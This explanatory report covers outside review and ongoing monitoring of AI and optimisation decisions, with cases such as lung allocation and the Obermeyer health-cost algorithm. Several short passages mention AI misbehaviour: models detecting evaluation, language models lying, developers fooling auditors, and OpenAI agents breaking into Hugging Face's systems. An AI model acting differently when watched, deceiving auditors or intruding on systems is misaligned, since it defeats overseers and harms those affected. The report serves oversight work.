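# Outside Review and Long-Term Monitoring of Decisions Made by AI and Optimisation Models

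## What is being checked, and why is a test before launch not enough?

An optimisation model is a procedure that picks the option that scores best on a stated objective within stated limits. Transplant networks use such models to rank patients for donated organs, advertising platforms use them to choose which advertisement a person sees, and public agencies use them to set how much home care someone receives. Some of these models use machine learning, while others are points tables that a committee wrote and anyone could apply with a calculator. The operator is the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions. Outside review means someone other than the operator examines those decisions, and long-term monitoring means someone keeps measuring them for as long as the system runs.

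### A prediction is not yet a decision

US law defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The *Glossary of Terms* from NTIA, the federal agency for telecommunications policy, reproduces this wording. Which of these three outputs a system produces matters a good deal to anyone checking it.

An optimisation model has an objective, which is the quantity to maximise or minimise; constraints, such as a budget, which the chosen option must satisfy; and inputs, which are the facts and estimates about each case. The decision result is the model's output for a case, which may be an allocation, a ranking, a score or a classification. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for researchers, Liu (2026) writes the common linear version as choosing a decision *w* from a set of allowed decisions to minimise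 the total cost *c·w*. The operator seldom knows the true costs *c* in advance, so it predicts them from what it can observe and feeds the predictions into the optimisation.

Suppose a care agency has ten hours of help to give out, and each applicant receives either all the hours they need or none.

| Person | Hours needed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 5 | 7 |
| C | 5 | 6 |

Serving A alone yields 9 and leaves four hours unused. Serving A with either B or C would take eleven hours, which is too many. Serving B and C takes exactly ten hours and yields 13, so the model chooses them. A gets nothing, even though A would gain more than anyone else, both in total and per hour.

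If B really needs six hours, B and C no longer fit together, nor does any other pair, so the best choice becomes A alone. A one-hour error in one estimate has moved the care from two people to a third. If B needs only four hours, A and B fit together and yield 16, so an hour's error in the other direction also changes the best choice. Yet the agency could misjudge A's benefit quite badly without doing harm, because the model picks B and C for any value below 13.

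This is why average accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of decisions. If the agency estimates A's benefit at 14 when it is really 9, the model serves A and achieves 9 when 13 was possible, a loss of 4. If the agency estimates it at 4, the error is the same size but the loss is zero. The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) gives a two-item example in which two predictions with equal error lead to different losses. Liu's formula for the decision loss is *c·w\*(ĉ) − c·w\*(c)*, which is the true cost of the decision based on the prediction *ĉ* minus the true cost of the best decision. An error about B's hours is worse than this formula allows for, because it affects a constraint. The agency would have promised eleven hours of care when it had only ten. Liu notes that the statistical theory becomes much harder when the limits are uncertain.

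Better predictions can even make decisions worse. In one of Liu's examples, a traveller chooses between two routes. One has a fixed cost of 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised by a single number *x*. The traveller should switch routes at about *x* = 1. A line that fits the cost data closely puts the switch at *x* = 4, while a line with a visibly worse fit puts it close to 1.

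Even if every prediction were perfect, someone would still have had to choose the objective and the constraint. An agency that wanted to serve whoever gains most would pick A from the same estimates. An eleventh hour of care would raise the best total from 13 to 16, which better prediction could not do if the estimates were already right. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) gives mathematical conditions under which better prediction is worth more than wider access to the resource being allocated.

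In American lung transplantation, the objective used to rank patients affects who gets priority. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the country's organ allocation, ranks candidates for each donated lung by a composite score. Expected survival on the waiting list and expected survival after the transplant each accounted for a quarter of the points, according to the *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from HRSA, the federal health agency that oversees the network. Placement efficiency, which rewards short distances between hospitals, accounted for 10%. The network has since raised that weight to 15% and cut all the others in proportion, which can change the ranking even if every patient's survival forecast stays the same. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, whose study RT Magazine summarised, found that patients who are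 hard to match, such as those with blood type O, lose more priority when a policy emphasises distance. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group campaigning against the change, says the network's own expert lung committee opposed it unanimously. A reviewer who checked only the accuracy of the survival forecasts could not help settle this dispute over the weights.

### Four kinds of check, and who carries them out

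Validation tests whether a system serves its purpose in real use. The glossary entry *validation* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the usual international definition: objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses the same definition. But the glossary also lists a much weaker sense, in which something is valid if it passes a pre-defined set of tests. An operator who calls a model "validated" could mean either.

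The weaker sense is verification, a check that a system or report meets a fixed specification. A system can pass verification and still fail at its job if the specification leaves out something important. Carnahan and Phelps (2018) give an example in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer on product testing. A buyer wants to know that a coffee pot is electrically safe, but the applicable standard covers the cord and not the heating element, so a pot that meets the standard can still give someone a shock.

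An audit is a structured examination against stated criteria, ending in a report. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit* adds that auditors must not be responsible for what they examine. Continuous monitoring is repeated measurement of a system in use, with rules for when a result triggers action.

At the care agency, verification would confirm that the software never hands out more than ten hours and always finds the highest total. Validation would test whether B and C are better off, and whether the care programme's purpose is to achieve the highest total. An auditor would compare the assessed hours in a sample of case files with the agency's written rules and report the discrepancies. Monitoring would mean checking every month how far assessed hours differed from hours used, and sending cases back for reassessment when the gap passed a set limit.

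The terms for who does the checking are used inconsistently. Sources agree that a first-party check is one an organisation carries out on its own system, but they differ on the second party. In product standards, the second party is the customer, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) describes second-party testing as the work of a purchaser or user. In writing on AI audits, the second party is more often a contractor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, counts consulting firms that work for the developer as second parties and reserves "third party" for independent organisations with no contract with the developer. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would still call a consultant paid by the company a third party, although the payment may disqualify the work as external oversight.

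Readers therefore learn little from the labels until they know the contract. For outside checks, a reviewer is a person or body that examines a system it neither built nor operates. Third-party validation is that reviewer's test of whether the system's decisions serve their stated purpose in real use. Who pays the reviewer remains a problem even when the reviewer is independent in this sense.

### What a test before launch misses

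Operators commonly test AI systems before release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) consider such tests valuable but limited, because most take place in controlled settings that leave out much of what happens in real use (*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, NIST AI 800-4).

Sometimes the test itself is wrong. The lung score described above replaced an older system on 9 March 2023. A 2021 simulation had predicted that patients with blood type O would receive transplants at a higher rate under the new rules. Three months after launch, HRSA's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* reported that lung transplants had risen by 15.9% and that the number of patients who left the waiting list because they had died or become too sick had fallen from 52 to 30. These totals did not show that transplants to type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276.

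The cause came to light in July 2023. The simulation had let type O patients accept lungs from donors of any blood type, but they can take only type O lungs. From 27 September the network gave type O patients 5 points out of 100 for their blood type, up from 0.455. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared transplant rates in the months before and after the correction, adjusting for differences such as urgency, height and hospital. The rate for type O patients had risen by 29% (95% confidence interval 13% to 47%). This returned it to roughly its level under the old system, according to figures in HRSA's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent*.

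Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected score had applied from the start. About 58 more transplants would have gone to type O patients in the first six and a half months. Total deaths on the waiting list would have stayed at about 105, but with between four and five fewer among type O patients and about four more among type A patients.

Testing before launch can still be useful. This mistake was in a simulation, and an outsider with access to the code might well have caught it in 2021. But a simulation contains its builders' assumptions, so it cannot expose an assumption they never thought to question. A simple count of real transplants by blood type exposed this one within months.

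Other gaps would remain however careful the test. Conditions change, for one. B has a fall, needs six hours instead of five, and the plan that was best on Monday is impossible by Friday. (The name for such change, when it makes a model less accurate, is drift.)

People also use a model's output in ways its designers did not plan for. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) reviews research that includes findings that people tend to depart from algorithmic predictions and struggle to judge how well an algorithm performs. Such departures are documented in lung allocation. In the first months of the new score, the number of registrations with at least one exception request rose from 38 to 120, though HRSA notes that the new rules also allowed a patient to have several exceptions at once. In October 2025, HRSA documented a rise in organs given to patients outside the ranked order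 and found that it correlated with the launch of the score in 2023. This preliminary analysis does not show that the score caused the rise. But when an organ goes to a patient outside the ranked order, the quality of the ranking is irrelevant in that case, and a simulation of the ranking alone would not reveal the departure.

Some effects become visible only at scale or over time. Rao and colleagues cite work on harms that are spread across thousands of people and may be invisible in any single case, and on AI agents whose effects may be delayed and diffuse. In the lung score, a quarter of the original points depended on expected survival five years after the transplant. The first patients to receive lungs under that score will reach five years in March 2028, and until then nobody can fully compare the forecast with what happened to the patients it selected. By then, the decisions may also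 have shaped the data the operator uses to judge them, which is called a feedback loop.

### How NIST defines monitoring

In AI 800-4, which NIST released in March 2026, Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment period as the time after a system goes into at least partial operation. They define monitoring as any measurement in that period, whether continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. This is broader than continuous monitoring in the strict sense, because it does not require repeated measurement or a rule for acting on the result.

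The team began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, partly with the help of three large language models. It then held three workshops in April and May 2025 and extended the review to 87 papers. The report puts total attendance at more than 250, but its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted participants' comments and excerpts from the papers into the six categories that remained. The right-hand column below applies each category to the care agency.

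| Category | What it measures | A question for the care agency |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Do the assessed hours still match the hours people use? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure provides consistent service | Does every new assessment reach the model in time? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Do staff follow the result, and can they explain it to A? |
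| Security | Where the system is open to attack or misuse | Can someone inflate a benefit score to obtain more hours? |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Does A have a legal right to care that the model ignores? |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide downstream effects, for example on human flourishing | Do people with large needs go without care year after year? |

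These six categories describe what practitioners and researchers talk about. Nobody has shown that monitoring all six catches more failures than monitoring two, and Rao and colleagues do not claim that it does. They present the list of unsolved problems as their main contribution, and some of those problems are very basic. Participants asked who should do the monitoring, how often, and how it differs from an audit. They wanted performance baselines and thresholds that would trigger a review. One said that third-party evaluations are often one-off events.

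The report focuses on generative AI, which produces text or images, but according to a footnote its concepts are also relevant to other types of AI and machine learning. Its categories do seem to apply that widely, and they fit a hand-written points table just as well. Some of its reasons for monitoring apply less widely. Unlike a points table, a generative model can answer the same request differently on two occasions, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated.

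According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to examine how monitoring and logging should change so that organisations can detect and investigate AI incidents. The NIST centre that produced AI 800-4, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has been renamed to include "Super Intelligence".

The report's sixth category concerns wide effects on people, but Rao and colleagues cover only measurements of a system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out societal indicators and broader economic trends. The care agency's own records could show that A received no hours. Finding out whether A later went into hospital, or whether a daughter gave up work to provide the care, would require data that the agency's system does not hold.

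## What does an outside reviewer test, and what access does that take?

Outside reviewers can choose from six main tests. Each can catch failures the others miss, and each needs different access. Black-box access, the most limited kind in the table, lets a reviewer send inputs and see outputs but not look inside the system.

| Test | What the reviewer does | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
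| Recomputation | Works out the result again from the inputs | Case records, plus the rules or the code |
| Objective and proxies | Asks whether the model pursues the quantity that matters | The stated objective, and a separate measure of what it stands for |
| Outcomes | Compares predictions with what happened | Stored predictions and later outcomes for the same people |
| Groups | Compares results between groups of people | Decisions, group membership and enough cases |
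| Paired cases | Submits two cases that differ in one feature | Black-box access |
| Whole process | Follows cases from application to final decision | Records from every stage, and interviews with staff |

A reviewer can verify a decision by recomputing it. For the care agency's three applicants, the reviewer can do this by hand. With a more complicated model, the reviewer has to rerun the code, which works only if the operator kept the inputs and the version of the code used for the original decision. If the results match, that shows only that the operator followed its own rules.

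### When cost stands in for illness

The best-known failure of an objective comes from American health care. Many hospitals there run care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a study of one such product at a large academic hospital. They had risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

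The developer had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A reviewer who only compared predictions with costs would have passed the product. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for White patients. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year. The researchers point to barriers such as transport and work, and to the way the health system treats Black patients. Because of this gap in spending, the scores understated Black patients' need for care relative to White patients'.

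The study's most quoted figures are 17.7% and 46.5%, the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile before and after a simulated correction of the bias. They are quoted as shares of the patients given extra help, but they don't describe everyone who enrolled. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the line with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two candidates for a swap were equally ill. It used patients' actual illnesses, which no model has in advance, and it never brought in a sicker White patient from below the line. When the team trained new models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the top group was 14.1% when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. That increase is a better guide to what a repaired model could achieve.

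Changing the target also had little effect on how well the model identified patients with costs the programme might prevent. The health-based model's top group accounted for 18.2% of the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, against 18.7% for the cost-based model's top group. The difference was larger for total costs, at 12.1% and 16.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. Together they tried a prediction target that combined health with cost. Among patients with the same scores, this cut the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

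On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but it defended only the product's verification, and the regulators were questioning its validity.

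It is hard to tell how much changed afterwards. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate Finance Committee in written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms were still in use, but gave no count.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone independent had evaluated it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an outside test on 38,455 hospitalisations, in which the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Nobody had recognised this in routine use, because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't tell from them how the model performs across a hospital.

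The test can mislead when the operator acts on the predictions. If extra nursing keeps a high-scoring patient well, the score will look like an overestimate. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before they used patients' health to judge the scores. Sometimes the outcome that matters never occurs. The care agency, for example, cannot observe what A would have gained from six hours of help, because A received none.

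### Comparing groups, and how many cases that takes

Suppose a reviewer suspects that a system selects 20% of one group and 16% of another. The second rate is four-fifths of the first, which is also the usual American benchmark for the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by another's. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.16 × 0.84) ÷ (0.20 − 0.16)² ≈ 1,440

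The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if no gap exists, a reviewer would wrongly report one in 5% of tests. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the reviewer would detect a real four-point gap four times out of five. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap.

Because of that square, small gaps take many more cases to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 18% takes about 6,000 cases per group. A reviewer with only 200 per group would miss even the original four-point gap more than four times out of five. An agency that decides 300 cases a year, split evenly between the groups, would need almost ten years to accumulate enough cases to detect that four-point gap reliably. A report of "no significant difference" from such an agency means very little unless the reviewer states how small a difference the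 test could have detected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes calculating this minimum for each group.

Small groups also produce false alarms, particularly when a reviewer compares many of them against a fixed threshold. Out of 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one will on average look significant even if the system treats everyone alike. (Repeated testing over time creates the same problem.)

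Reviewers can answer some questions with fewer cases. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method can identify cost as a biased target in health-care claims data using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients.

The reviewer must also decide which groups to compare, because a check by race alone can miss a gap between women and men. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) describes a new audit of data from the Obermeyer study, with one model fitted to cost and another to the number of conditions. The cost model overestimated the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men, while the model fitted to conditions showed no such gap.

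Equal rates across groups do not prove that a model is fair either. Ferrara points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the totals. Individuals who have the penalised feature but not the favoured one still lose out.

### Submitting paired cases

In a paired test, the reviewer submits two cases that are identical except for one feature, such as age, and checks whether the results differ. On an advertising platform, the two cases would be advertisements. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference in the results must come from that feature.

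With an optimisation model, the reviewer must also keep all the other cases fixed, because they compete for the same budget. Suppose a reviewer resubmits B's case to the care agency, changing only the age to a higher one, and B's estimated benefit falls from 7 to 4. B and C together still yield 10, which beats A's 9, so the model still serves B and C. If B's benefit falls to 2 instead, B and C together yield only 8 and the model serves A. C then loses care too, although C's file has not changed. To detect the drop from 7 to 4 as well as this change in who is served, the reviewer needs to see the benefit estimates and not only the final decisions.

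More seriously, paired tests can miss bias that comes from the target a model is trained to predict. The model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied is a major case of this bias. It did not use race as an input, so two records that differed only in race would have received the same score, and a paired test would have found no bias.

### Following the whole process

At the hospital in the Obermeyer study, the score was only a screening tool, and enrolment depended largely on how doctors responded to it. Their oversight corrected only a small part of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

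An audit from August 2026 follows a process in much more detail. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The process has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
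3. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords.
4. The analyst runs the search on TalentClue.
5. The platform returns the matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. A reviewer who checked only these totals would have reported a fair system and missed the gender differences in shortlisting rates within particular kinds of job.

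| Comparison | Shortlisting rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men, jobs under €15,000 | 9.53% and 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Women and men, jobs at €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% and 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Women and men, jobs over €24,000 | 6.74% and 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Women and men, part-time jobs | 12.12% and 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Women and men, full-time jobs | 9.00% and 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Non-binary people and men | 3.51% and 11.89% | 0.295 |
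| Other EU nationals and Spaniards | 5.80% and 10.27% | 0.565 |

The vacancies matched to women also had minimum salaries that were €1,147 lower on average. This gap appeared in 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12, whereas chance would produce a significant gap in only one. Among people aged 46 to 55, the agency shortlisted 13.3% of men and 10.4% of women. People over 55 did not appear in the data, although they make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency had failed to reach them, its searches had excluded them, or someone had removed them from the dataset.

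Some of these results are weaker than others. The significance tests assume that entries are independent, but one candidate can appear in many entries, so the very small p-values probably overstate the evidence. Gender was missing from 24% of records. The figure for non-binary people, which Galdón-Clavell calls indicative, is based on 285 entries, about ten of which led to a shortlisting. None of the 285 reached an employer, but only one or two would be expected to at the rate for Spanish candidates, which is about half a percent. The figures for people from outside the EU are inconsistent. The audit puts the size of this group at 242 and the share forwarded to employers at 0.077%, but even one person out of 242 would be 0.41%.

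The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on candidates' qualifications, skills or work experience. Without these data, the audit could not compare equally qualified men and women. The audit shows where in the process the differences arise, but not whether the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts caused them.

Better records would have narrowed this down. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but the agency did not record when they did so, which keywords they used, or why they left someone out. The agency could not see the candidates the platform failed to return, and employers did not tell it whom they hired or why. Neither the agency nor the auditor had access to TalentClue's matching rules.

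The findings also depended on which year was examined. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Halving the men's and women's rates would only have halved the gap, so something else also changed. Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether the process had become fairer or the mix of candidates and vacancies had shifted.

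### How much access is enough?

Companies often refuse to open their models to reviewers, on the grounds that they would expose trade secrets. In the Senate testimony, Obermeyer argues that this need not prevent a review. Buyers and regulators can test whether an algorithm accurately predicts what it is supposed to predict, for everyone, without knowing how it works inside. They do need independent data on outcomes. (Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such tests, and discloses this.)

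This is convincing for finding a problem, but explaining one usually takes more access. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the problem they found to the use of cost as the model's target because they knew what the target was. They wrote that outsiders without such information can only guess. They got what they needed through a hospital that used the product, without the manufacturer's help. Barcelona Activa was also a customer, but it had never received such information and so could not pass it on. A buyer who wants to allow outside review should therefore secure the necessary access in the purchase contract, as Galdón-Clavell recommends.

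Goyal, Cen and Ho (25 November 2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used simulations, not mathematical proofs, to try to measure how much different kinds of access are worth. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They then varied how much access a probe had to the inside of the model under review, how many queries it could make, and the probe's size, which was their measure of computing power.

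One task was to estimate the gap between two groups' average results for 1,650 small classifiers trained on artificial data with five input features. On a scale from 0 to 1, a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and additional queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, since the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

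Access mattered much more when the simulated developer cheated by answering some queries with the model's response to a different input. Probes given only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing at telling honest answers from swapped ones. Their score stayed at about 0.50, where 1 is perfect, however many queries they made. On average, access to the raw number behind each answer raised the score by 0.08, and access to the model's internal layers raised it by about another 0.11.

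The third task used probes to detect lies by four large language models. Access to one internal layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added almost nothing. With the most data and full access, probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds.

The simulated auditors could estimate group gaps with at most 100 queries because they had learned from 1,155 similar models whose true gaps the researchers already knew, an advantage that real auditors lack. A plain comparison of 50 cases per group, at selection rates of 20% and 16%, has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, which is larger than the gap itself. The paper also covers only one definition of fairness, the difference in average results, and a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same access. The results therefore don't establish how many queries a regulator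 should demand from a real operator, but they support matching the access to the question. They also suggest that black-box access is a poor basis for review if the operator might be dishonest.

The terms of a review can limit it as much as the technology does. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

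### Is the reviewer looking at the real system?

An operator could show the reviewer a well-behaved version of its system and use another for the public. It could also recognise the reviewer's queries and answer them differently, or change the system the week after the review. Obermeyer and colleagues largely avoided these risks because they used scores the hospital had already produced for real patients. A reviewer can similarly collect decision letters from a sample of applicants and compare them with the operator's records.

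*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a technical safeguard for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant proposals. These agencies have good reason to keep the model and scoring instructions secret, because applicants could otherwise tailor their proposals to them. But a rejected applicant may want evidence that the agency used the approved model and gave it the proposal as submitted.

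The design, published in April 2026, uses remote attestation, which is cryptographic proof of which software a distant computer has loaded. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. The process works as follows:

1. The agency publishes a signed list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software.
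2. It runs the model in a protected area of a processor, which the operator of the machine cannot read or alter. At start-up, the processor calculates a hash of everything loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the result with the published list. The signed record must also contain a new random number, so that the agency cannot reuse an old record.
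4. For each proposal, software in the protected area signs a bundle containing the model's output, a timestamp, and hashes of the original file, the cleaned text that the model received and the output.

If the agency loads a different rubric, the hashes will not match the list. If someone changes a score afterwards, the signature will be invalid. An appeal board can check both without seeing the model or the rubric.

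This shows which software ran but not whether the software is any good, as Bicakci stresses. The cost-based health algorithm would have passed all of these checks. The proof also depends on the chip manufacturer's keys and on the hardware having no flaws. If the agency keeps the list of approved hashes itself, it has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer an independent custodian.

Other loopholes lie outside the signed run. An agency could score a proposal twice and log only the result it preferred, unless the reviewer can also count the runs. Attestation also cannot show how the human panel used the score, because the panel makes the final funding decision and the agency records it separately. For allocation systems, the signed record would have to cover everyone in the round. At the care agency, for example, B's result depends on A's and C's files as well as B's own.

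Bicakci reports no measurements of the design's speed or cost, but expects a model to run more slowly in a protected area. A stronger alternative, the zero-knowledge proof, would show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the model, but Bicakci considers that it takes far too much computation for large language models at present. An agency that uses a published points table needs neither method, because anyone with the case records can recompute the results.

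## How are decisions watched between reviews?

A review covers the cases and the software version the reviewer saw, and either can change the following week. Continuous monitoring covers the time until the next review. The operator usually does this monitoring because it holds the records, but an outside reviewer can later check the logs, recalculate the measures and see what staff did about each alarm.

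*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework that Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, uses to monitor its own AI. Each monitoring plan specifies which measures to track, when to review them, who must act when they change and what that person must do. The measures cover whether the software is running, whether it is still accurate, and whether clinicians and patients still benefit from it.

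### From log entry to action

Nobody can monitor what the operator never recorded. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose MedLog, a standard record for every use of a medical AI model. It has nine fields:

1. a header with the time and an identifier
2. the model and its version
3. the person or program that called it
4. the patient or claim concerned
5. the inputs
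6. internal workings, such as documents the model looked up
7. the output
8. the outcome
9. feedback from users

The software writes the first five fields when the model starts, so a record exists even if the model fails. It can add the outcome months later under the same identifier. For an optimisation model, the record would also have to include the budget, the weights and everyone else in the round.

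Logging is harder when parts of a system run on different machines. Participants in NIST's workshops raised this problem. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that communication delays make it impossible to record the state of many AI agents at the same instant. Logs also contain private information. Noori and colleagues suggest storing references to clinical data instead of copies, and keeping detailed traces only for a sample of cases or after a major update.

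The next step is to choose what to measure. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists signals a hospital can watch, including alert rates, clusters of cases in which clinicians overrode the system, processing times, IT tickets and near-miss reports. Most of these are available within days, but accuracy can't be measured until outcomes are known.

Each measure needs a baseline, which is its value when the system is working acceptably. A baseline from a small sample is too uncertain to be much use. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, describe a rule that takes this into account. It triggers an alarm when

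*L* > *U* + tolerance,

where *L* is a cautious low estimate of the average error since launch and *U* is a cautious high estimate of the baseline error. One simple formula for *U* adds √(ln(1/δ) ÷ 2*n*) to the measured error, where *n* is the number of baseline cases and δ is the accepted chance that *U* is too low. Suppose the measured error is 10% and δ is 2.5%. With 1,000 baseline cases, *U* is 14.3%. With 100 cases it is 23.6%, so the error rate could double without an alarm.

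A model's performance also varies when nothing is wrong. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*, a review of AI in hospitals, cites a COVID-19 diagnostic model that kept an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 19 weeks after launch. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In quarters of that 19-week period, the model's AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.74, so an alarm set at 0.68 could have gone off without any lasting decline.

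*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends two thresholds, one for a warning and one for stopping. The alarm must go to someone with the authority to act, because a data scientist who cannot suspend the system can only pass the alarm on. IHI, a health care quality organisation, reports that some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT professional. At NIST's workshops, a participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list this as an open question.

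Possible responses range from a review to withdrawing the system. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* lists recalibrating, retraining and restricting the system as intermediate steps, depending on the risk. Sources disagree about retraining. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) includes a checklist that requires, at minimum, that the operator retrain the model if drift reaches a threshold. *High Time for Pathology AI* treats retraining as one option after staff have found the cause. Finding the cause first is safer because retraining cannot repair a broken data feed or a badly chosen objective. When making any change, the operator should keep the previous version ready to restore.

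A plan for the care agency might look like this, with invented figures:

| Measure | Baseline | Alarm | Who acts | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants' ages and assessed needs | Last year's applicants | Significant change of at least 10 points | Data analyst | Find out who is applying and why |
| Hours used minus hours assessed | Average gap in the first six months | Gap grows by more than one hour | Care manager | Reassess recent cases |
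| Share of applicants served | Last year's share | Significant change of at least 5 points | Programme director | Rerun old rounds on the current software |
| Hours promised beyond the budget | Zero | Any | Programme director | Stop and allocate by hand |

NIST gives no rule for how often to check. Participants asked whether checks should follow the calendar or respond to events, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" *Keeping an Eye on AI* uses both, with a weekly or monthly review and an extra one after an incident, a sudden shift or a software update. How often to check also depends on the number of cases. An agency that decides 25 cases a month would learn little from checking its selection rate every day, but should check the budget in every round.

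### Inputs, outcomes and decisions can change separately

Between reviews, the people who apply may change, the same kind of person may start to have different outcomes, or the system may start to make different decisions about the same people. Each change needs a different response, so it helps to test for them separately.

For inputs, a common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one variable in two periods:

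*D* = max |*F*₀(*x*) − *F*₁(*x*)|

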